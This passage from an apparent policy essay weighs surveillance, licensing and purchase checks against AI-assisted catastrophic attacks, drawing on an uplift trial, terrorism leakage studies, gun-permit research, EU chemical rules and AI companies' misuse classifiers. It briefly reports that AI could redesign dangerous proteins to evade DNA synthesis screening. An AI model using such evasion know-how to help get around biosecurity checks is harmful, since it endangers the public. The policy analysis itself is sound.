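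Rising test scores are still a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was better than 94% of virologists at answering troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet a few months later, access to o3 and several other leading models did not help more of the beginners in the trial finish the core tasks. Higher scores in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that more beginners would finish now. Rodriguez and colleagues' work is better evidence, because they identified specific mistakes that held people back and found that newer models avoid them.

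Repeating the trial would be better still. The first one cost $1.9 million, far less than any serious monitoring scheme would, and METR's author wants such trials about twice a year. There is only one large laboratory result so far, which isn't enough to measure a trend. The pace of improvement is a good reason to prepare controls and keep testing, but it doesn't show that beginners have already become dangerous, or when they will.

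### What is the chance that an attempt succeeds?

In the worked example at the start, one attempt in ten succeeded, so s was 10%. That is probably much too high for a beginner trying to start an epidemic with the AI of mid-2025. Only nine of the 153 people in the trial, or about 6%, completed the core tasks, and they had a laboratory and materials. A real attacker would also have to do everything the trial left out, though a determined one could take longer than the trial allowed.

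Small improvements at each stage of an attack can greatly raise the overall chance of success, because the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five hard stages and a beginner has a 30% chance of getting through each. Then s is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely at every stage, each chance rises to 42% and s rises to about 1 in 77, a fivefold increase. If AI helps with only two of the stages, s is about 1 in 210. The trial's estimate of 1.4 is so uncertain that the true increase could be much larger, or zero.

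There is even less evidence about trained people. The anthrax letters suggest that an insider can kill a few people, but they provide almost no evidence about his chance of killing a million. No published trial has measured how much AI helps an experienced biologist make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and for good reason nobody is likely to run one with a real pathogen.

The historical record puts a rough upper limit on N × w × s. No individual or small group is known to have started a deadly epidemic on purpose in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. If such attacks happened at an average rate of 0.12 a year, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. If a billion people had been able to make an attempt and one in a million of them had tried each year, the chance that an attempt succeeded, s, was probably below about 1 in 8,000. But if hardly anyone tried, s could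 have been far higher, and the absence of attacks would be very weak evidence of how hard they are.

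## Can the dangerous few be found in advance?

How well screening works depends partly on how many people want to cause a catastrophe. The rarer they are, the more people a system will wrongly flag for each dangerous person it finds.

### How many people want a catastrophe?

The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, asked readers to choose between two worlds in *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016). In world A, nearly everyone can get weapons that could destroy the world. World B has only one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can access. World B is safer if the people in both worlds are alike, but not if everyone in A is peaceful and many people in B are eager to use the weapon. Torres complained that scholars had said little about who would use such weapons.

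Torres (2023) has since tried to fill this gap. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four goals: killing much of humanity, destroying civilization, triggering an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. There are historical examples of each, so we know that some people have such goals. But we can't tell from these examples how many do, because historical records mostly cover people who acted or announced their views.

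People may also announce a view and never act on it. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes the Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation to press a button that killed millions of people. Linkola spent most of his life as a fisherman and writer, and as far as anyone knows he never attacked anybody.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's guess for a broader group is more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people. The second figure is about a thousand times the first, but they don't contradict each other because the first is a minimum and the second covers more kinds of people.

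Airline pilots offer a rough check, because almost any of them could kill a hundred people. Between 1994 and 2023, investigators blamed pilots for deliberately crashing about five airliners with passengers on board, although other investigators disputed some of these findings. If there were 250,000 airline pilots in an average year, about one in 1.5 million did this each year. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate might be higher in the general population. One in a million is therefore a reasonable guess for the share of people who would kill a planeload of strangers. It is probably too high for the share who would try to end civilization, because a suicidal pilot who kills 150 passengers doesn't necessarily want to kill a billion people.

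Many of the people known to have sought mass death also had another goal. Aum Shinrikyo's leader expected to emerge from an apocalyptic war as a new Christ. RISE, a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members, so a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable would have been useless to it. People who want extinction for its own sake have no such limits, but there are presumably fewer of them.

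Kallenborn and Ackerman find it somewhat reassuring that destroying humanity alone would be difficult. A group would have a better chance, but its members would have to share an ideology that favours mass death, and few ideologies do. The main candidates are extreme environmentalism and the belief that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Another is the philosophical view that reducing suffering is all that matters, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

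Groups are also bad at keeping secrets. RISE collapsed in 1972 after some of its recruits went to the authorities. An AI system that could do the work of several accomplices would remove both protections, because the attacker would no longer need to persuade or trust anyone.

### One alarm in a thousand

Suppose a billion people use a tool, and 1,000 of them are planning serious harm. A screening test catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 990 of the 1,000 but also flags about a million innocent people, so only about one in every 1,000 people flagged is planning harm.

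The general formula uses the base rate b, the share of dangerous people the test catches d, and the share of innocent people it flags f:

Share of alarms that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When dangerous people are very rare, the share of alarms that are right is close to b × d / f. Raising d hardly helps, because it is already 99%. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example.

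Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve if it has to cover everything a person does in a year. If the software scores messages one at a time and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, an innocent person who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

The obvious remedy is to check each alarm again. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, and an investigator spends a week on each case the reviewer refers. Suppose also that each recognizes 90% of the dangerous people and clears 99% of the innocent ones.

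| After this stage | Dangerous people still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right | Dangerous people missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Ten-minute review | 891 | about 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 109 |
| Week-long investigation | 802 | about 100 | 8 in 9 | 198 |

Even with a million false alarms, the reviews would need only 93 people and the investigations about 240, assuming each person works 1,800 hours a year. A large company or a government could easily pay for that. The more serious problem, shown in the last column, is that every stage that clears innocent people also clears some dangerous ones. The system misses about one dangerous person in five, while the hardest case in the worked example at the start required stopping 99.99% of attempts.

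The reviewers may also do worse than this. They could wrongly flag a novelist who asks how a character might poison a city, for the same reason the software did. If reviewers cleared only 90% of the innocent people, about 100,000 of them would go on to the next stage, fewer than one flag in 100 would be right, and the investigations would need more than 2,200 staff.

This supports step 4 of the argument, that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous few. But it also counts against step 5, because a state that watches everyone still has to find the same few people in the data it collects. Defenders can answer that the state would look for acts, which may be far more distinctive than the people who commit them. For example, far fewer people assemble a particular weapon than are angry and isolated. This is a good answer wherever the preparations differ from ordinary activity.

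### Searching records for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hoped that computers could find terrorists by looking for patterns in records of purchases, travel and telephone calls. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this would fail.

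Their first reason was the number of false positives. A 99% accurate test that screened the roughly 300 million people in the United States for the 19 hijackers would have flagged about 3 million innocent people. Their second reason was that terrorism is too rare and too varied for a computer to learn what planning looks like. A bank can train its software on thousands of known frauds a year, but there were only one or two major terrorist attacks every few years, each planned differently. Looking for any unusual behaviour would not help, because terrorists could try to act normally.

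Soon after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. His first search produced 32,000 names. He eventually cut the list to the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, five of whom were hijackers.

Jonas and Harper treat this as a failure, since more than 99% of the names were wrong and Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how. But five in 1,200 is one in 240, compared with one in about 16 million for the whole population. If Asher had produced the same list in August 2001, the FBI could have investigated everyone on it. Their second objection is much stronger, because before the attacks Asher wouldn't have known which characteristics to look for. His list also left out 14 of the 19 hijackers.

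Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start with known suspects and trace their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. The CIA learned that March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles but didn't tell the FBI. The FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar only in late August 2001, and gave the job to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Yet al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone book, and the hijackers shared homes, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number.

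This works well against a network, but it gives investigators no lead to someone who works alone and has never met a known terrorist, the kind of attacker who worried Joy and Rees.

In testimony to the US Senate, the policy analyst Kim Taipale (2007) answered the Cato paper. He argued that counterterrorism needed predictive tools, and that technical features such as tamper-proof audit records would let familiar forms of oversight control them. Audit records could discourage abuse, but they wouldn't supply the examples of terrorist planning that the tools lack.

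The lack of examples matters less now than it did in 2006, because an AI model can interpret what a message means. It can recognize a message about poisoning a reservoir without having studied thousands of earlier cases. It still has to tell a plot from a joke, a novel or a chemistry lesson, so Jonas and Harper's point about false positives holds up better than their point about patterns.

### Everyone's telephone records

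The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting American telephone records in bulk after the 2001 attacks. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could search for a number only if an official found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. They could then see its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that last group.

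The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined whether this had worked. The board is an independent body within the US government, and it had access to classified material. The intelligence agencies had listed 54 successes from two surveillance programmes, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The board studied those 12 and counted what the records had contributed, allowing one case to count in several ways:

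- In seven cases they added or confirmed details about suspects or plots that the government already knew about.
- In five they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no connection to the United States.
- In four they gave the FBI telephone numbers quickly during an urgent investigation.
- In one they arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack.

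The board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover or stop a plot. It accepted that intelligence can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue, but it saw little evidence that the programme had achieved more than ordinary requests for particular people's records would have. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members opposed this.

Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one in 2015. According to the board's findings, which Setzer (2020) summarizes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, the narrower programme had led to 15 intelligence reports by 2019. Only two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have, and one of those two led to an investigation.

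These findings are strong evidence against collecting everyone's telephone records, but weaker evidence against surveillance in general. Every search started from a number that was already suspicious, so the NSA was not trying to pick dangerous strangers out of the whole population. Call records also reveal very little about what people are doing. Bostrom's cameras, or a company that reads its customers' messages, would reveal much more. The most important finding here is that authorities who had a lead rarely needed everybody else's records to follow it.

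### Friends and relatives often know

Other people often know about a lone attacker's plans. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. In 79% of cases, other people knew about the attacker's extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that he intended to commit terrorism, and in 58% somebody knew details of his preparations. The attackers had no common profile.

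A study of Europe by RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, found that a lower share of lone attackers, 46%, had revealed their extreme views or intentions to someone else, which researchers call leakage. Religiously inspired attackers more often told friends or family, who accounted for 45% of their leakage, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers. The two studies used different cases and definitions, so the true share may depend a lot on the country and on how much investigators later found out.

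Both studies also start with attackers and look backwards, so neither measures how many people say alarming things and never act on them. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, ten people are planning an attack and 64% of them tell a relative. If one adult in 10,000 says something similar without meaning it, relatives will hear roughly 10,000 empty threats and six real ones. That ratio is about as bad as the software's in the earlier example. But a sister or a friend can judge whether the person always talks this way, and can ask him about it.

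*The Base Rate Study* compares lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the general public. The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed and to have criminal convictions, military experience, a history of substance abuse or a diagnosed mental disorder. They were less likely to have children or to have been to university. Millions of harmless people fit this description, so it would be useless for picking out suspects. It would also have missed Kaczynski and Ivins, who both had doctorates and no criminal record. People who can make unusually dangerous weapons may well differ from the average terrorist.

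### How the FBI found Kaczynski

The police arrested Kaczynski in 1996, almost 18 years after his first bomb. The FBI led a task force that grew to more than 150 full-time staff. It examined bomb fragments and looked for connections between the victims, but Kaczynski used scrap materials anybody could get and chose most of his targets through library research. Theories about his occupation ranged from aircraft mechanic to scientist.

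In September 1995, the Washington Post published Ted Kaczynski's manifesto. The FBI had supported publication, partly because a reader might recognize the author. Thousands of people suggested suspects. Linda Patrik, who was married to Kaczynski's brother David, had begun to suspect Ted, though she had never met him. David at first thought the idea was absurd, but when he read the manifesto, some of its arguments and phrases, such as "cool-headed logicians", reminded him of Ted's letters.

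The family gave the FBI letters and a copy of the 1971 essay in which Kaczynski had first blamed technology for the growth of rules. Analysts compared these with the manifesto and concluded that the same person had almost certainly written them all. Their conclusion helped the FBI get a warrant to search his cabin, where agents found a finished bomb.

A phrase that meant nothing to the task force alarmed someone who had been reading Ted Kaczynski's letters for years. But his brother recognized him only after Kaczynski had killed three people and published 35,000 words. Kaczynski was also more isolated than most lone attackers and apparently told nobody about his plans. So his case is better evidence for asking the public to help solve crimes than for relying on families to prevent them.

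The cameras Bostrom describes would arguably have caught Kaczynski building his first bomb. Modern software could also have matched the manifesto almost immediately to the essay in his family's papers, if it had access to both. But without David's help, the state would have needed to collect private writing from millions of people to get the essay, and it would have had nothing to compare that writing with until the manifesto appeared.

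### When imperfect screening is good enough

Defenders of monitoring can use some of this evidence. According to *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, lone-actor attacks are virtually always planned, so there is usually time when somebody could notice. Several small chances of discovery can also add up to a large one. If an attack requires ten suspicious steps, and the authorities have an independent 30% chance of noticing each, the attacker has less than a 3% chance of completing all ten unnoticed. This argument fails if the steps look innocent, or if an attacker who can hide one can hide them all.

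Watching a particular activity can also raise the base rate considerably. Suppose that 100,000 of the billion users ask for detailed help with a dangerous virus, and that 100 of these are planning harm. The same test would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100 innocent ones, so about half of its alarms would be right. It would probably make more mistakes in this group, because a virologist's questions look more like an attacker's than most people's do. But even if it wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent users, about one alarm in 50 would be right, which is 20 times the proportion from screening everyone for every kind of harm.

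This is the defenders' best reply to the false-positive problem, and it supports watching one tool or activity instead of the whole population. The test would miss the other 900 people planning harm, but society can usually survive an attack with a knife or a gun. It would also miss anyone who got the same help from an open-weight model running on their own computer.

A model could also do the ten-minute reviews for far less than 93 people would cost, and it could read a year of someone's conversations instead of a single message, which should make it easier to recognize a novelist. AI companies' misuse classifiers already do some of this sorting. But a second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and people still have to investigate the remaining cases. Cheaper review also doesn't reduce the harm to an innocent person who loses an account or gets a visit from the police.

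Finally, a system can deter people without catching everyone. A 50% chance of arrest would put off most extortionists. It might even influence an attacker who is willing to die, since he presumably wants to succeed first. If he expects the police to discover him halfway through making a virus, he may use a gun instead. People would still die, but far fewer than in an epidemic.

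## How well do existing licences and purchase checks work?

Under a licence or purchase check, an official or seller screens only the people who ask for something dangerous, rather than the whole population. Governments already require such checks for bomb ingredients, germs and guns, and banks do something similar with money. But researchers have measured the effect on crime for very few of these checks, and the best evidence is on handguns.

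### Five sets of checks

| What people want | What triggers the check | What the check covers | Who can refuse | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb ingredients (EU) | Buying a restricted chemical | Identity and intended use, plus criminal record and storage for private applicants | Licensing authority or seller | Sellers keep records for 18 months and report suspicious orders within 24 hours |
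| Dangerous pathogens (US) | Access to a listed germ or toxin | FBI search of criminal, immigration, terrorism and some mental health records | Federal health or agriculture department | A new check at least every three years, and inspections of the laboratory |
| Handguns (some US states) | Buying a handgun | Identity and criminal record, and in some states fingerprints and safety training | Police or sheriff | The permit expires, and the state can revoke it |
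| Synthetic DNA (mostly voluntary) | Placing an order | The DNA sequence and the customer | The company | The company keeps records and may alert the police |
| Bank services (most countries) | Opening an account, then moving money | Identity, purpose of the account and unusual payments | The bank | The bank reports its suspicions to a government unit, usually in secret |

All five start from capability, since everyone who wants the item has to go through the check. Evidence of intent comes in later, when a seller or bank finds a customer's behaviour suspicious enough to report.

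### Handgun permits in Connecticut and Missouri

The nearest thing to an experiment on licensing comes from two American states that made opposite changes. In October 1995 Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun, with a background check and at least eight hours of safety training. In August 2007 Missouri abolished its long-standing rule that buyers apply for a permit in person at the sheriff's office, even for private sales.

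In 2015 Kara Rudolph and colleagues compared Connecticut with a weighted mixture of other states whose gun homicide rate had closely matched Connecticut's before the law. In the ten years after the law, Connecticut had about 40% fewer gun homicides than the mixture. Homicides by other means showed no similar gap, so a general fall in violence probably wasn't the explanation. But most of the mixture was Rhode Island, where a handful of murders can change the rate a lot. The economist John Lott, a well-known critic of gun control, also objected that the law looked much less effective if the comparison continued past 2005. A 2020 study by Alexander McCourt and colleagues gave his objection some support. It extended the period to 2017 and estimated a fall of 28%.

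Daniel Webster and colleagues estimated in 2014 that gun homicides in Missouri rose by about 23% after the repeal. Missouri's rate might have diverged from other states' even without the repeal, so Raiden Hasegawa and colleagues (2019) compared it separately with states that had started with higher homicide rates and states that had started with lower ones. Assuming the true effect lay between the two results, they estimated an increase of 17% to 27%. McCourt and colleagues, who included later years, estimated 47%. Killings in St. Louis rose sharply after 2014 for reasons that may have had little to do with permits, so the lower estimates are probably safer to rely on.

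Webster co-authored all four studies, and the evidence on permits comes from only two states. But the results point the same way for a law's introduction and for a law's repeal, which would be unlikely if permits had no effect. After Missouri's repeal, the share of guns used in crimes there that had first been sold in the state also rose, from just over half to about 70%. McCourt and colleagues found no fall in gun homicides in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks at the point of sale but had no such permits. Having to apply to the police beforehand may therefore deter people who would be willing to fill in a form at a shop, or who buy guns for someone else.

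For ordinary murder, 28% is a very good result. But in the worked example at the start, society had one catastrophic attack a decade and had to stop 90% of attempts to make the risk tolerable. A law that stopped 28% would still leave one attack every 14 years. Also, the people who stay away from a sheriff's office are mostly those whom trouble and risk can deter, while the catastrophic-harm argument is about people who can't be deterred that way.

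### Bomb ingredients

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, bans private individuals from buying, possessing or using certain chemicals above set concentrations. Member states may make some exceptions by issuing licences that last up to three years. Officials have to consider whether applicants need the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, where they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. Officials must refuse a licence if they have reasonable doubts about the applicant's purpose.

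A business doesn't need a licence, but the seller must ask who the customer is, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for, then judge whether the answers are consistent. For a longer list of chemicals that anyone may buy, sellers only have to watch for suspicious orders and report them, even if they refuse the sale.

An earlier regulation, from 2013, let member states choose a register instead of a ban or a licence, much as Mill had proposed for poison. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) concludes that registering sales "does not deter or prevent criminals" from getting the chemicals, and the 2019 regulation dropped the option. A register is unlikely to deter a buyer who plans to die in the attack. However, the Commission doesn't provide data on how many buyers a register put off. It also complained that under the 2013 rules companies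 could buy chemicals for which they had no professional need, many sellers didn't know their duties, and criminals went to countries with laxer rules or to online sellers.

The 2013 regulation reduced the amount of bomb ingredients on sale to the public, and sellers reported more suspicious orders. Attackers still made the bombs used in Paris, Brussels and Manchester between 2015 and 2017. Nobody knows how many other plots collapsed, or never began, for lack of ingredients, so these attacks don't show that the controls failed.

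The evidence from other countries has the same gap. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2017) could not determine whether Australia's voluntary code for chemical sellers had worked, because Australia passed several other counterterrorism laws at around the same time. It also could not determine whether Canada's rules, which require buyers to show photo identification and state their purpose, had affected terrorism. The evidence on the burden to honest people is better. Some EU countries received far fewer licence applications after the first year, which suggests that most private users had found adequate substitutes.

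The 2019 regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026. Later that month, *ProtectEU* (2026), a Commission counterterrorism plan, described the regulation as under review. *ProtectEU* reports that terrorist incidents in the EU rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023, then fell to 58 in 2024. These totals include every kind of attack, so they provide almost no evidence of whether the chemical controls work. No published study appears to estimate how many bombings the regulation has prevented.

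### What drug chemicals add

Governments also restrict the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and there are enough cases to measure the effects. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures, most of them American and aimed at methamphetamine. They count 14 of the measures as effective. Some of these had large effects. One doubled the drug's price, and another cut recent use by 43%. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years.

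Giommoni and colleagues give three reasons why the other 23 measures failed. Some restricted chemicals that producers weren't using, others affected only small producers, and in the remaining cases suppliers found new sources or routes. In about a quarter of the studies, there was also a high risk that the measure's effect was mixed up with the effect of something else that happened at the same time.

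How far this applies to mass murder is debatable. Drug producers need a steady supply, so even a partial shortage hurts them, whereas an attacker may need to get past the controls only once. But producers also have customers, money and years to find a way round each new rule, and a lone attacker usually has none of these. The review is decent evidence that a well-chosen control on a physical ingredient can work for a while, but it also suggests that most controls are not well chosen or don't remain so.

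### Germs and synthetic DNA

American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the federal government, and everyone with access must have a security risk assessment. The FBI checks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal charge, illegal drug use, a past commitment to a mental institution or suspected links to terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether employees are suitable and monitor them afterwards. Fewer than 300 organisations have been registered in recent years, so inspectors can visit them.

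Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks these assessments have prevented, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because such attacks were extremely rare even before the rules existed. In 2009, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national scheme for tougher personnel screening, partly because there was little evidence that such screening could predict who would become dangerous.

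Orders for synthetic DNA usually go through a different kind of check, because the product can reveal what the customer wants. The company's software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee looks into the order and the customer, and can refuse the sale. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body founded in 2009, have agreed to screen orders this way, and the consortium has said they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

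The law has moved slowly. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, starting the following spring. An executive order in May 2025 required a revised policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a biotechnology law. EU laws usually take more than a year to agree and longer to apply, so this one is unlikely to bind anyone before 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance. As of late 2026, whether a company screens its customers still appears to depend mostly on its own policy and its larger customers' demands.

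In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, tested purchase checks by ordering pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the pieces. The test didn't study actual attacks, the pieces were harmless by themselves, and some companies have presumably improved their checks since. But checks that stop only two orders in 38 provide almost no protection, because a buyer refused by one company can order from another.

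### Millions of bank reports

Banks have had to monitor their own customers for longer than any other kind of company. El Harras and Salahddine (2025) describe the usual process in *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law*. A bank first establishes who a new customer is, who really owns the money and what the account is for. Software then flags unusual transactions, and an employee examines each alert. If the employee can't find an innocent explanation, the bank reports the transaction to a national financial intelligence unit.

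American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they examined about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4% of the reports. If law enforcement followed up 4% of all the reports from the 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further.

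Banks want to file fewer reports, so they have a reason to stress how few get a response. The 4% figure also leaves out many uses of the reports, because American agents can search the database without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency say that well over 80% of the cases they recommended for prosecution in recent years involved someone who appeared in a bank filing. But those filings include routine reports of large cash payments, and appearing in one doesn't mean that it helped solve the case. The reports seem most useful for learning more about people the police already suspect, as the NSA's telephone records were.

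There is even less evidence that the system reduces crime. About two-thirds of the 33 studies that El Harras and Salahddine reviewed were quantitative, using methods such as statistical modelling and tests of the software. Better software would reduce false alarms, which they call a key challenge, but we still wouldn't know how much laundering or terrorism the reports prevent. Europol estimates that European governments confiscated only about 1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

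Bank records are also a poor way to find a lone attacker. Drug traffickers have to move large sums repeatedly, while someone planning an attack with a van or a few household products can pay for it from their wages.

### When a licence works

Licences work best when a dangerous activity depends on a physical thing that is hard to make at home. A few laboratories hold most of the worst germs, so guarding them addresses much of the danger. Handguns are harder to control because Americans already own hundreds of millions of guns, though permits seem to help somewhat. Knowledge is even harder to control because sellers can't count it as they can litres of acid, and nobody can take back a published method. This is one reason identity checks for AI tools raise problems of their own.

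The number of sellers also matters. One rogue supplier among five is easy to find. When thousands of shops and websites sell a product, the authorities can't visit them all, and buyers will learn which ones don't check their customers.

The third condition is a legitimate use that somebody can check. It is possible to check that a farmer who orders fertilizer has land, but no document can disprove a man's claim that he wants a handgun to protect himself. The checks burden honest people least when those people have a good substitute for the restricted product, as the private users of restricted chemicals apparently did.

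These conditions also indicate where a licence will fail. It can fail through insiders who have passed the check, such as Ivins, the anthrax researcher, who had a security clearance. The institution responsible for checking can also fail. Danske Bank let huge sums of suspicious money through its Estonian branch, for which it agreed to pay about $2 billion. Because a licence concentrates capability in its holders, who they are matters more when the licence is more valuable.

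People can also get around controls by using substitutes. Makers of illegal drugs have turned to what the European Commission calls designer precursors, chemicals with hardly any legitimate use that are not on the existing lists. The Commission's consultation *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* asked how serious the threat from unlisted bomb ingredients was. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software used to screen synthetic DNA missed many of them. A software patch caught most but not all of these. Whoever maintains a list has to keep revising it, and an attacker can wait for a gap. Controls can still save lives if they push an attacker to a less deadly weapon, such as a knife.

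Finally, the rules don't cover some sellers, who may be in another country, sell privately, or belong to an industry whose standards are voluntary. Sellers who ignore the rules can profit from them by serving customers whom other sellers refuse.

### Competence, character and need

A driving test measures competence by having an examiner watch the candidate do what the licence allows. Bad drivers rarely want to drive badly, so they have no reason to hide it, and many give up or take more lessons. If the test is too easy, the accident figures will eventually show it.

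Gun permits and access to pathogens depend mainly on the applicant's character. Officials have to predict what someone will choose to do, possibly years ahead, from facts such as convictions and hospital records, and applicants know which answers officials want. These checks still work to some extent for handguns, because people with a criminal record commit a large share of gun murders and refusing them permits screens out many future killers. The checks work much worse for rare and unusual crimes. Neither Kaczynski nor Ivins, for example, had a criminal record.

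The Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed his airliner was qualified to fly it, and his training made the crime possible. Doctors had recently judged him unfit for work, but he hid this from the airline. A call from a doctor to the airline might have revealed the danger, which a flying test could not have done.

A licence meant to prevent deliberate catastrophic harm has to test character, and a test of competence can even be counterproductive. A rule that only skilled virologists may handle a virus is worth having because it prevents accidents, but it also means that any licence holder who intends to kill will be a skilled virologist. Training requirements do help indirectly, because training takes time and puts applicants in contact with teachers and colleagues who may notice something odd.

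The argument depends on judging applicants' character, which officials are worst at. A defender of licensing can reply that a licence can reduce the number of people who get the tool even if it doesn't identify the would-be murderers. EU officials do some of this when they ask what an applicant needs a chemical for. Need is easier to check than character, because an official can verify that an applicant has a workshop or a farm.

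Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people want to buy a dangerous material, 10,000 of them need it for their work, and would-be attackers are spread evenly among the million. A search of criminal records that catches one attacker in five would cut the danger by 20%. A test of need that nobody could cheat would cut it by 99%. If one in ten of the attackers without a genuine need faked one, the test would still cut the danger by about 89%. That is more than four times the reduction from the records search, and almost the 90% required in the easier case of the worked example.

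The drawback is that 990,000 people go without, nearly all of them harmless. This is why Mill objected to requiring a doctor's certificate to buy poison. His objection is weak against a ban on private stocks of a deadly virus, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory has a use for one, but much stronger against restrictions on a tool that ordinary people use every day for purposes they couldn't document and shouldn't have to.

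## How do AI companies monitor users, and when do they tell the police?

AI companies let almost anyone use a chatbot without a licence, but they monitor what people do with it. Software checks every customer's messages, employees read a small fraction of them, and companies very occasionally report someone to the police.

### From a message to the police

OpenAI and Anthropic have described their procedures in blog posts, system cards and privacy policies. The details differ, but the process usually goes like this:

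1. A misuse classifier scores the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. For biology, OpenAI's 2025 models used a fast program to pick out messages on the subject and a slower reasoning model to judge how dangerous they were.
2. If the score is high, the system blocks the answer. The model may also refuse by itself.
3. Other software looks for patterns across many messages. Anthropic has had a model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries, which can reveal a fraud made up of steps that each look innocent.
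4. Employees read some of the conversations that the software has flagged.
5. The company warns the user or bans the account.
6. In rare cases, the company tells the police.

OpenAI explained in an August 2025 blog post when it might report users to the police. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt other people, and could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, OpenAI did not refer people who threatened only to harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

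Scanning every user's conversations has become cheap. Anthropic's early 2025 classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running a model. In January 2026 the company described a version that added about 1%, because it first checks signals inside the model and runs a larger classifier only when they look suspicious. Anthropic said the new version wrongly refused about one harmless request in 2,000.

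AI companies often ban users. Anthropic reported banning more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025, and it restored fewer than one in 20 of those whose owners appealed. But companies ban people for spam, fraud and many other things, so the total is a poor guide to how many users were planning violence.

### How long do companies keep conversations?

A company can review a past conversation only if it kept a copy. Under their 2025 policies, both OpenAI and Anthropic generally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. If Anthropic's classifier had flagged a conversation, the company could keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A court can override these policies. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, and the order stayed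 in force until September.

Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores none of their conversations. Classifiers can still block a dangerous answer as it appears, but no employee can later read the conversation that led to it. Microsoft also lets approved customers of its cloud service turn off human review. These exemptions make sense for hospitals and law firms, which have their own duty of confidentiality. A stranger planning an attack would find it hard to get an exemption, but an insider like Ivins, the anthrax researcher, might already work for an organisation that has one.

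### What Clio hides

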